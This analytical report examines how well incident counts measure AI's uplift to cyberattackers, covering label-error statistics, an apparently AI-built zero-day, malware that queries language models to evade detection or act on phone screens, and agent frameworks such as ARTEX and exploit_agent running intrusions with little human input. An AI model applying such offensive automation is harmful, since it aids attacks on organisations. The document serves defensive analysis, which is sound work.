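Suppose investigators sort attacks into two groups, "AI" and "no AI", and compare them. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the fraction of attacks labelled "AI" that really used it. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the fraction labelled "no AI" that really did not. If the mislabelled attacks are otherwise typical of the group they truly belong to, then

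measured difference = true difference × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Suppose attackers break into an average of ten companies a year if they use AI and four if they don't, a true difference of six. If 90% of the attackers labelled "AI" really used it (a PPV of 0.9), that group averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 companies. If 60% of those labelled "no AI" really didn't use it (an NPV of 0.6), that group averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. The measured difference is three, half the true one. If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the labels are uninformative and the measured difference is zero. If they add up to less than 1, AI users appear to break into fewer companies than non-users, when they actually break into more.

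The earlier formula for a comparison group in which a share p secretly uses AI is the special case where PPV is 1 and NPV is 1 − p.

These errors matter a lot for rare techniques. With samples like those discussed earlier, the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 0.6 percentage points. A true gap of one point would just be detectable with perfect labels, but with a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.6, the measured gap would shrink to half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

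The labels can also get worse as AI use becomes more common, even if investigators' methods don't change. For example, a test might flag 90% of attacks that used AI and 10% of those that didn't. If half of all attacks use AI, PPV and NPV are both 0.9, and the measured difference is 80% of the true one. If 950 of every 1,000 attacks use AI, the test flags 855 of these and 5 of the other 50, so PPV is above 0.99. But it labels 140 attacks "no AI", and only 45 of those labels are correct, so NPV falls to 0.32 and the measured difference is about 32% of the true one.

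In principle, analysts could correct for this by dividing the measured difference by (PPV + NPV − 1). With a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.6, they would divide by 0.5, which doubles both the difference and its margin of error. They would also need to know NPV, which is hard because hardly any trace can prove that an attacker didn't use AI, even though a leaked log can prove that one did, as in the VoidLink case.

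The formula fails when the label depends on the result under study. Suppose AI has no effect on speed, and investigators label every intrusion "AI" if the intruder spreads through the network within an hour. All the attacks labelled "AI" will be fast and all the others slow, so AI will seem to have a large effect. Labelling attacks by the comments left in careless code creates the opposite bias, because it puts the worst AI-written malware in the "AI" group and leaves the best in the other. A study therefore needs labels based on something other than the outcome, such as prompt logs when the outcome is speed.

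### Two published counts

Security companies publish counts of AI attacks despite these difficulties. Palmer reports that CrowdStrike counted an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. That percentage means little without the starting number, since it could describe a rise from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

The wording also suggests that CrowdStrike classified attackers rather than individual attacks. Suppose a gang carried out 50 attacks a year and first used AI in 2025, for a few emails. If every attack by an AI-enabled group counts, this gang adds 50 to the 2025 total, although it attacked no more often than before and used AI in only a few attacks.

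IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four of the breaches it studied, a 56% increase on the previous year's report, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That implies a share of about 16% the year before. The study covered 602 organisations, so one in four is about 150 breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to deepfakes (convincing fake voices or videos) and AI-enabled malware.

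Security Management also reports that attackers used generative AI to deceive employees (social engineering) in 45% of attacks, and used AI-generated malware in 19%. The 45% must refer only to AI-driven breaches, since only a quarter of all breaches involved AI. On that reading, about 68 of the 602 breaches involved deception with AI, and about 29 involved AI-generated malware. Investigators often rely on style to decide whether an email or a phone call came from AI, so many of these labels may rest on weak evidence.

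| | CrowdStrike | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 89% increase | One in four, up 56% |
| What it counts | Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" | Breaches in which attackers used AI |
| Period | 2025, compared with 2024 | March 2025 to February 2026, compared with the previous report |
| Whose attacks | Those CrowdStrike tracked | Those on 602 breached organisations |

Adding these figures makes no sense, because one is a growth rate and the other a share, and the same breach could appear in both. They are also hard to compare, because CrowdStrike's figure can include failed attacks, while every organisation in IBM's study suffered a breach. IBM's breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, so the study leaves out both minor incidents and the largest thefts.

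The two growth rates also can't be compared directly, because CrowdStrike's 89% is growth in a count and IBM's 56% is growth in a share. If every kind of attack had increased by 89%, CrowdStrike's count would have risen by 89% while AI's share of attacks stayed the same. IBM's share can't keep growing at this rate, because three more increases of 56% would take it from 25% to about 95%, and a fourth would take it past 100%. A slowdown in IBM's figure over the next few years would therefore not necessarily mean that attackers are losing interest in AI.

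Readers can also confuse attacks that use AI with attacks on AI. Security Management gives the average cost of a breach as $6 million and links the rise to attackers' use of AI. IBM's own page gives an average of $4.99 million and lists the $6 million figure only for model inversion, in which an attacker extracts the data used to train an AI model. An attacker can do that without using AI.

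## Have attackers used AI to do anything new?

Even a perfect count of attacks that used AI would not show whether any attacker did something new. As before, "new" can refer to the flaw, the technique, the combination of techniques or, most loosely, the use of a rare technique. Google has published most of the strongest candidates for something new, because it can see misuse of its Gemini models and investigates break-ins through Mandiant.

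### The exploit Google found in May 2026

In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first it had seen. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw before the maker has released a fix. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminals were working together on a plan to attack many organisations at once. Google's analysts examined their exploits and found a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google did not name the tool or the criminals.

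Two-factor authentication adds a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, after the password. The flaw affected only that second check, so the attackers still needed a valid username and password. The tool's developer had made an assumption about what could be trusted and written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule that everyone must pass the second check.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. There is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The script had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and explanatory notes like those in a programming tutorial. It also gave the flaw an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for severity. The score is stronger evidence than the formatting, because criminals have little reason to rate a flaw they are keeping secret.

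The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker, because it depends on what kind of flaw it was. Testers' automated tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they miss code that runs correctly but makes a bad assumption. Language models can read the code, work out what the developer intended and notice where the code contradicts it. But people can do this too. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, found that attackers frequently exploited logic and design flaws in appliances that companies use. A person could have found the May flaw by reading the tool's public code, and then had a model write the script.

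If the criminals found the flaw themselves, AI saved them some programming, but if the model found it, AI may have given them something they could not have got otherwise. Descriptions of the case don't make this difference clear. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a summary by Larsen, a member of Google's team, refers to an exploit developed "with the assistance of AI", while CyberScoop called it an exploit "developed by artificial intelligence". Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, so it has no record of their requests that could show who found the flaw.

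Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a fix. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the campaign. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with the exploit's use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Nobody has reported any victims. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, because Google recognised AI's role from text that a more careful criminal would have deleted.

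The May flaw was new, but attackers have long logged in with real passwords and then exploited a flaw to get past the next check.

### One more count for a common technique

If the campaign had gone ahead, analysts would probably have coded each break-in as Valid Accounts (T1078) and Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190). In a dataset of 1,000 incidents, 300 of them coded T1190, adding 50 break-ins from this campaign would raise the share coded T1190 from 30% to 33%. A campaign that exploited a flaw from 2019 in the same tool, against 50 organisations that had never installed the fix, would change the figures in the same way. If the analysts counted attackers instead of incidents, either campaign would add one to the count for each technique.

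ATT&CK has a separate entry for writing exploits, under Develop Capabilities, but it too covers both old and new flaws. Victims' records also seldom include the attackers' preparation.

The first known zero-day exploit developed with AI may not appear in either incident data or AI companies' records of misuse. Incident data would not include it if Google stopped the campaign in time. Google's records of Gemini accounts would not include it because the criminals apparently used another company's model, and that company would have a record of the misuse only if it caught them.

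### Malware that sends prompts to a model

Malware that uses a language model while it runs is a better candidate for a new technique. Ordinary malware carries its instructions in its own code or receives them from the attacker's server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware Google had found that instead sends a prompt to a model over the internet and acts on the reply.

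One such program is LameHug, which Russian state-backed hackers used against Ukraine. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and it was the first such program Google had seen in live operations. It runs whatever Windows commands the model returns. The hackers could have written those commands in advance and stored them in the program. Leaving them out makes the program harder to recognise from its code, but the program fails if the model's service is unavailable or the reply is wrong. CrowdStrike's researchers saw no meaningful gain over traditional malware.

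PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, every hour in one version, so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its developer had switched off the function that replaced the old code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device. Viruses that alter their own code have existed since about 1990. A model might produce more varied disguises than the older methods, but Google did not report testing this.

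Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that gets the code for its next stage from Gemini and runs it in memory, leaving no file on the disk. That stage then downloads more malware. Google suspected that one person or a small group with modest skills was behind HONESTCUE and was still testing the idea.

The May report has the most interesting example, PROMPTSPY, an Android program discovered by the security company ESET. PROMPTSPY converts the phone's screen into text and sends it to Gemini along with a goal. Gemini returns an action and a screen position, and the program simulates a tap there. Google contrasts this with conventional Android back doors, which depend heavily on a person giving commands. A fixed script can also tap the screen, but its developer has to anticipate each screen, while a model can interpret screens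 the developer never saw.

ESET initially saw PROMPTSPY use the model only to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Google found that the main prompt did not fix the goal and concluded that the developer probably intended other uses. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and infrastructure, found no apps containing the malware in its Play store, and did not report the number of victims.

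Whether these programs use a new technique depends on how much it matters where the commands come from. To a defender watching the network, malware that fetches commands from a model resembles malware that fetches them from an attacker's server, a technique ATT&CK has long covered. But when a model supplies the command, no person has written or approved it. This matters little for PROMPTSTEAL, whose task is predictable, and more for PROMPTSPY, whose next action depends on how the model interprets the screen.

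### An exploit with nobody at the keyboard

In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes the evidence, which came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI models. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after their makers announced a fix, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

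The software makers had already released fixes for these flaws, and attackers compared old and new versions of software long before language models. The only new part is that software completed the whole sequence without a person. The server also held stolen data, but the attacker could have obtained it with other scripts on the server, which guessed passwords and planted web shells, so the data does not prove that the automated exploits worked. Google also warns of a flood of AI-written exploits that "are claimed to work but don't".

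The table shows whether each of these cases is new in each of the four senses. "Arguably" means the answer depends on whether a model is just another source of commands or code.

| Case | New flaw | New technique | New combination | Rare technique | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 exploit | Yes | No | No | No | Planned, possibly never used |
| PROMPTSTEAL | No | Arguably | No | No | Used against Ukraine |
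| PROMPTFLUX | No | No | No | No | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | No | Arguably | No | No | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | No | Arguably | Arguably | No | Unknown number of victims |
| exploit_agent | No | No | Yes | No | Attacks launched, success unclear |

None of the six counts as rare because an analyst would probably code each under common techniques, such as disguising code or collecting files.

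### More detailed records

Analysts could separate zero-days from old flaws if they recorded more than techniques. Most published flaws receive a CVE identifier, a public number unique to that flaw. By recording this identifier, the date of the fix and the date of the first attack, analysts could distinguish the May exploit from an attack on a flaw fixed in 2019.

CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and companies that run cloud services often fix flaws without requesting a CVE identifier, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Google therefore had to judge which flaws AI had probably found. Half of those could let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's computer, compared with 26% of the rest. But Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their AI tools.

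Labelling flaws by who found them could also make defenders' use of AI look like attackers' use of it. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did so within seven days. Google's account doesn't show that any of the six used AI.

Another possible measure is the complexity of the exploit, such as how many flaws it combines and how many defences it overcomes. The May exploit used one flaw and needed a password. In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that the security company XBOW had used AI to combine three Chrome flaws in six days, allowing it to run code on Windows. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reported that a model had built five working chains of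 exploits against major platforms in laboratory tests. The one zero-day exploit that Google has traced to criminals using AI is therefore far simpler than those researchers have already built with AI.

Complexity is a poor guide to harm, however. Charrier and colleagues note that some simple flaws in company software give attackers reliable control without the difficult work that browser exploits require. Criminals who want many victims have good reason to prefer these simpler flaws.

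Counting malicious files would exaggerate the amount of new malware when a program rewrites itself. If PROMPTFLUX worked as planned and changed every hour, one infected computer would produce 168 different files in a week. A count of files would record all 168 as new malware, while a count of malware families would record one. Counting families is better, but it would give PROMPTFLUX the same weight as any other new family.

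Recording the order and timing of attack steps would reveal more about exploit_agent and PROMPTSPY. Investigators could measure how long after a fix the first exploit appeared, or check whether the same malware took different actions on different phones. A very short delay would not prove that AI was involved. Varied actions would be stronger evidence that something was reacting to each screen, but that could be a person controlling the phone remotely.

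### How often attackers find new flaws anyway

Attackers exploited new flaws long before they had AI models to help. Charrier and colleagues counted the zero-days that attackers exploited each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Those linked to groups after money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 over the preceding four years, so it can change by 20 or more without any special explanation. Criminal groups accounted for an average of eight a year. If such discoveries are independent of each other, chance alone typically moves a count of eight by about three either way (the square root of eight is 2.8), so one AI-developed exploit would not noticeably change the count.

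The May exploit might not belong in the table. Google counts a zero-day only if someone used it in real attacks before the fix was public, so a flaw that Google caught before the campaign began would not count.

Criminals also wouldn't need AI to attempt a campaign like the one planned in May. In 2025, attackers who claimed to belong to the CL0P extortion brand exploited at least one unknown flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before a fix existed, then emailed executives at numerous organisations claiming to have stolen data. CL0P is mainly associated with the group FIN11, and Google saw FIN11 or groups connected to it use zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. Other attackers buy access to zero-days from commercial surveillance companies. The planners of the May campaign may therefore have been able to find or buy another flaw without AI, in which case the new exploit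 AI gave them provided little uplift.

The counts of zero-days exploited by criminals are also too low. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google could link only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to specific attackers. Nine of those 42 (21%) were linked to financially motivated groups. If the same share applies to the other 48, criminals exploited about 19 zero-days that year. Some of the 48 may also have involved AI, in which case the baseline rate would include some AI-assisted attacks.

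The figures for 2026 are harder to explain as ordinary variation. Google recorded an average of 11 zero-days a month up to August, up from eight a month in 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 132, well above the earlier range. August had 22, so the first seven months averaged only about nine. If zero-days came independently at eight a month, 22 or more would occur in about one month in 30,000. Zero-days often come in batches, because one attack can combine several flaws, but batches alone are unlikely to account for the whole jump.

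The increase could come from attackers using AI, but defenders have also changed their behaviour. Published flaws of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and defenders who look harder for flaws may also notice more attacks already under way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. But Google also says the rise in exploitation does not come from "a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). It thinks attackers may be using AI to study newly published fixes and exploit those flaws before everyone has installed the fixes.

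Google's totals partly support this explanation. Attackers exploited 127 flaws in 2025, or 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month. If both totals include zero-days, about three of the extra seven a month were zero-days, and the other four were flaws that already had a fix. This is consistent with growing use of AI against known flaws, but the rise in zero-days is also substantial.

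### How Google's statements changed

In January 2025, Google said attackers were using Gemini to be more productive, not to gain novel capabilities. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google sounded more cautious in February 2026, saying it had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities" and that the experimental malware had brought no "revolutionary paradigm shifts". The zero-day report followed in May.

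These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Google used "new" in different senses. In January 2025 it was discussing what attackers could achieve, and in November it was discussing how their malware worked. PROMPTSTEAL fits both statements because its design is new but its results are ordinary. The February caution was about state-backed hackers and propagandists, whereas criminals were behind the May exploit.

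Google's sources of evidence also changed. The January 2025 finding was about misuse of Gemini, but the May script and the November server both came from attackers' own files. Google could therefore have reported more new behaviour even if attackers had not changed. Its reports also depend on what it happens to find. In February, three months after Anthropic had described the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Google had seen a tool that advertised autonomous agents but no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks.

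By September, Google was reporting much more automation. In one of its cases, described by CyberInsider, a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. The November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", which refers to how much of an attack software can carry out by itself. But in the passage that Markovic quotes, Google also says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gives stolen passwords and unpatched systems as examples.

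## Can AI help attackers greatly without new techniques?

Attackers can do far more harm with AI while using the same techniques as before. Expected harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. AI can increase these factors without changing the techniques, and a list of techniques includes none of them.

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year, and changes nothing else. The figures are invented:

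| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 |
| Successful attacks (2% of attempts) | 20 | 80 |
| Harm, at $50,000 per success | $1 million | $4 million |
| Successes that began with a stolen password | 8 (40%) | 32 (40%) |
| Successes that began with a phishing email | 6 (30%) | 24 (30%) |
| Successes that began with a known flaw | 6 (30%) | 24 (30%) |

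Harm quadruples, but each technique's share stays the same, as does the share of Verizon's category of rare techniques. The raw counts rise, but an analyst may not see the increase. An incident-response firm with enough staff for only ten cases a year would handle ten in both columns, with much the same mix of techniques.

Shares of successful attacks change only if AI helps some kinds of attack more than others. If attackers who exploit known flaws had four times as many successes and other attackers had the same number as before, known flaws would account for 24 of 38 successes, or 63%. Phishing's share would fall from 30% to 16%, even though just as many phishing attacks succeeded.

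The quadrupling also assumes that the extra attempts are as good as the old ones, but attackers may run out of easy victims. If only 100 organisations are vulnerable and each success hits one of them at random, 20 successes reach about 18 different organisations and 80 reach about 55, so the number of victims roughly triples.

### Risk models built from familiar steps

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models that apply this breakdown in detail. Each covers one kind of attack, such as ransomware or the disruption of infrastructure, by attackers at a given capability level, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. The team identified the ATT&CK tactics each attack requires and estimated the chance that an attacker completes each one.

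ATT&CK therefore supplies only one of the four factors, the chance of success, and that chance can rise a lot without a new technique. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker completes each one half the time, 3.1% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance to 60% at every step, 7.8% succeed, about two and a half times as many, with the same five techniques.

Volume uplift, the growth in the number of attacks, comes from the first two factors. As a ratio,

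volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

In the invented example, it is 4,000 ÷ 1,000, or 4. Because the factors multiply, the total effect can be large without a large change in any one of them. Harm doubles if each of the four rises by 19%, and a 19% rise in a single factor could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation from year to year.

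The team linked AI's effect on each factor to AI models' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other eight, the team used language models in the role of experts, and one human expert checked the models' uplift estimates for implausible values. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

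The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further when the team assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in both collections, and models have improved so much since then that this assumption may now be the more relevant one. The results showed no consistent difference in how much AI helped weak and strong attackers. AI helped most with Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code) and Impact (damage such as encrypting or destroying data). All three tactics are ordinary parts of a ransomware attack, so most of the estimated gain comes from AI helping with things attackers already do.

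The estimates are weakest for the quantities that matter most here, such as how many attackers there would be and how often they would try. The experts disagreed much more about these than about chances of success. The language models' estimates of the chances were close to the experts', but they often predicted much less uplift in the quantities, and the gap in total risk widened as the tasks got harder. The language models were also less uncertain than the experts, but that isn't evidence that they were right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The risk models are better evidence of how uplift can arise from familiar steps than of how large it is.

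### Agent frameworks in autumn 2026

Real attacks began to provide some of the missing figures in the autumn. Much of the evidence concerns agent frameworks, which connect AI models to hacking tools and let the models choose each step based on the result of the last. Most began as software for authorised security testing. The best known framework is ARTEX, a free, Chinese-made one.

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the more ambitious attackers starting to move from asking a chatbot for help to using agents. The headline of *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarizes the concern about scale. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on coping with "machine-speed intrusions". In November, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were mostly "still going after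 known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

Evidence on the number of attackers is rough. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, as Markovic reports. Researchers found more than 1,400 copies of ARTEX exposed on the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Those 140 or more suspicious installations don't give a count of attackers, because one group can run several and careful groups don't leave theirs exposed. Some of the other copies probably belong to legitimate testers. A new ARTEX user isn't necessarily a new attacker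 either, since an established gang may have changed tools. Attackers adopted the testing tools Cobalt Strike and Metasploit in the same way years ago, though ARTEX spread much faster, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026).

The evidence on attempts per attacker is better. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a spy group linked to China, began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. That is about 18 a day from a single ARTEX controller. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign run with Claude, had roughly 30 targets. The techniques were familiar, and a person still gave instructions at important points.

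CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI before, and the group's list of targets grew when it started. Comparing one group before and after it adopts AI is about as close as incident data can get to the missing baseline, since the people and their employer stay the same. But the group may have adopted ARTEX because somebody had ordered a bigger campaign, which would explain part of the growth. ARTEX also leaves recognisable traces, so CrowdStrike may have noticed targets that it would have missed when the group worked by hand.

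Success is harder to judge. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, at most 4.5% of those it attacked, but other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Nobody has published the group's earlier success rate for comparison. Google also didn't disclose how many organisations were breached by exploit_agent, the system that wrote and launched its own exploits, according to Matthews.

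For the same reason, autumn's reports are better evidence of a rise in attempts than of a rise in harm. By then, it had also become harder to compare attackers who use AI with those who don't. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's researchers thought it safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity. If so, that comparison is no longer possible, but researchers can still compare attackers who have handed whole stages of an attack to agents with those who only ask a chatbot for advice.

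### What Britain's cybersecurity agency saw

On 24 November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). Attackers had tried to exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* reported that some of these attacks caused downtime and others left the attackers with a foothold that agents or people could use later (Faisal, 2026).

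The NCSC found no new weaknesses but still saw "an uplift in capability" because, as Martin reports, the frameworks work faster than human attackers without them, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. Speed and low cost increase the number of attempts, while exhaustive searching and quick learning increase the chance of success. Low cost may also bring in new attackers.

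This judgement about Y₀, what attackers would have managed without AI, comes from people who had handled incidents of both kinds. It isn't a measurement, and the rise in reports doesn't make it one. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

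Late reports could explain this, but so could a difference in what the statements measure. If a gang that attacked 50 organisations a year by hand now attacks the same 50 with ARTEX, AI-assisted attacks rise by 50 and the total doesn't change. The gang saves labour, but volume uplift is 1, meaning no increase. Publicity may also have contributed. Once the FBI and security companies had described ARTEX's traces, victims knew what to look for, and may have reported attacks as AI-assisted in November that they would have reported as ordinary in August. To rule this out, the agency could count all attacks on a fixed group of organisations, whatever tools the attackers used.

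In its annual review chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Who bears the extra harm

If AI makes familiar attacks cheaper, poorly defended organisations should bear most of the increase in attacks. A criminal who wants money will attack a target when the chance of success times the expected gain exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose an attack on a neglected small firm has a 2% chance of yielding $10,000, making it worth $200 on average. That is too little if an attempt costs $500 in labour, but enough if an AI agent can do the work for $20. An attack on a well-maintained firm of the same size, with a 0.1% chance of success, is worth only $10, so it is unprofitable even at $20. An attack on a large company with the same 0.1% chance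 but a $5 million gain is worth $5,000, so it was already profitable at $500.

The NCSC's announcement of its annual review, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), makes a related argument that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

Exhaustive searching complicates this. Suppose a human intruder notices any given weakness 10% of the time and an agent notices it 90% of the time. If an organisation has ten weaknesses, the human has a 65% chance of finding at least one, and the agent is almost certain to. If it has only one, the chance rises from 10% to 90%, a much larger increase. The NCSC gives an example of the second case, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can now help attackers find in minutes. So neglected organisations may still suffer the most break-ins, while careful ones that overlooked one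 thing see the largest rise in risk.

Spies also choose victims that have information they want. Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. Few of these are probably small firms with neglected security. However, one Greek government body had probably not changed some of its mail server's keys since 2022.

Nobody has published a breakdown of AI-assisted attacks by how well defended the victims were. The NCSC's view that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen suggests that defences were weak. But after a break-in, an investigator can almost always name a precaution that would have stopped it.

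### What the absence of novelty proves

If AI can add to harm without new techniques, then not seeing new techniques should say little about whether it does. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing no novelty if there is uplift ÷ chance of seeing no novelty if there is none)

Suppose a new technique appears in 4% of months if AI is giving attackers uplift and in 2% of months if it isn't. A month without one is then 0.98 times as likely with uplift as without it (96% versus 98%), so someone who started at 50% would lower their probability of uplift to 49.5%. After a year without a new technique, it would be about 44%, if the months are independent. A single month with a new technique would double the odds of uplift, enough to cancel out almost three years without one.

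The result depends on how people think AI helps attackers. Someone who thinks it helps mainly by inventing techniques might expect a new one in 60% of months. The likelihood ratio for a month without one is then 0.40 ÷ 0.98, or 0.41, and three such months would lower the probability of this view from 50% to about 6%. A lack of new techniques is therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI regularly supplies them, but almost no evidence against the idea that it helps attackers do more with existing ones.

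If coders assign every behaviour to an existing ATT&CK entry, as they did under Anthropic's procedure, they will find no new techniques whether or not AI provides uplift. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the finding is not evidence for or against uplift.

A quiet autumn also doesn't mean the spring will be quiet. Attackers used mostly cheap models, and Vapor Panda's ARTEX ran largely on the Chinese model DeepSeek. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Attackers who get models this strong may behave differently from those who used weaker ones.

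### Why familiar techniques still matter to defenders

The reports of familiar techniques remain important. Verizon and the NCSC chiefly claim that existing defences still work, and that claim depends heavily on attackers using known weaknesses. A company facing an agent that tries stolen passwords needs to do what it should already have been doing, such as changing leaked passwords and installing fixes, rather than find a new kind of protection.

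The defences may have to work faster, though. Suppose a company installs every fix 30 days after its release. If attackers start exploiting the flaw on day 20, the company is exposed for 10 days, and if AI lets them start on day 1, it is exposed for 29. The technique and the defence are the same, but the exposure lasts nearly three times as long. In December the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies.

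Defenders also have an advantage for now, because the frameworks are noisy. Google says that they "trade stealth for velocity" (quoted in Markovic), but Google and the NCSC warn that this may change. Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces, according to *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

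Attackers can benefit from the frameworks even when the noise sets off defenders' alarms. If an agent makes five times as many attempts and the alarms halve its chance of success on each, attackers still get two and a half times as many break-ins. They would get fewer break-ins than before only if the alarms cut the success rate to less than a fifth of what it was.

### Measures that would show the uplift

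Five measures would reveal gains that technique lists miss. Each has an innocent explanation that investigators would have to exclude.

| Measure | What a gain from AI would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Time between steps | Shorter gaps, even where the intruder must interpret a result | Ordinary scripts or a larger team |
| Targets per attacker | One group attacking more organisations at once | Noisier tools, which investigators notice more often |
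| Cost | Less money and labour per attempt | Access to AI that somebody else pays for |
| Success rate | More break-ins per hundred attempts | A switch to easier targets |
| Attacker skill | Beginners completing steps at which they used to fail | Ready-made tools that use no AI |

Investigators have already recovered timings from some attacks. In *ARTEX Intrusions*, the security company Huntress counted more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. Zorz reports that Kaspersky studied a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the intruders broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI agent, it secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it spread to other machines, stole passwords and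 exported a database in less than an hour.

This campaign lets us compare work done by hand with work done by an agent inside the same victim, although the two did different jobs. The operation lasted three to four days after the agent was installed, but the reported bursts of activity add up to only about six hours. A person may have spent the rest of the time deciding what to do next, or been busy elsewhere. Analysts who recorded only the start and end dates would therefore miss most of the gain in speed.

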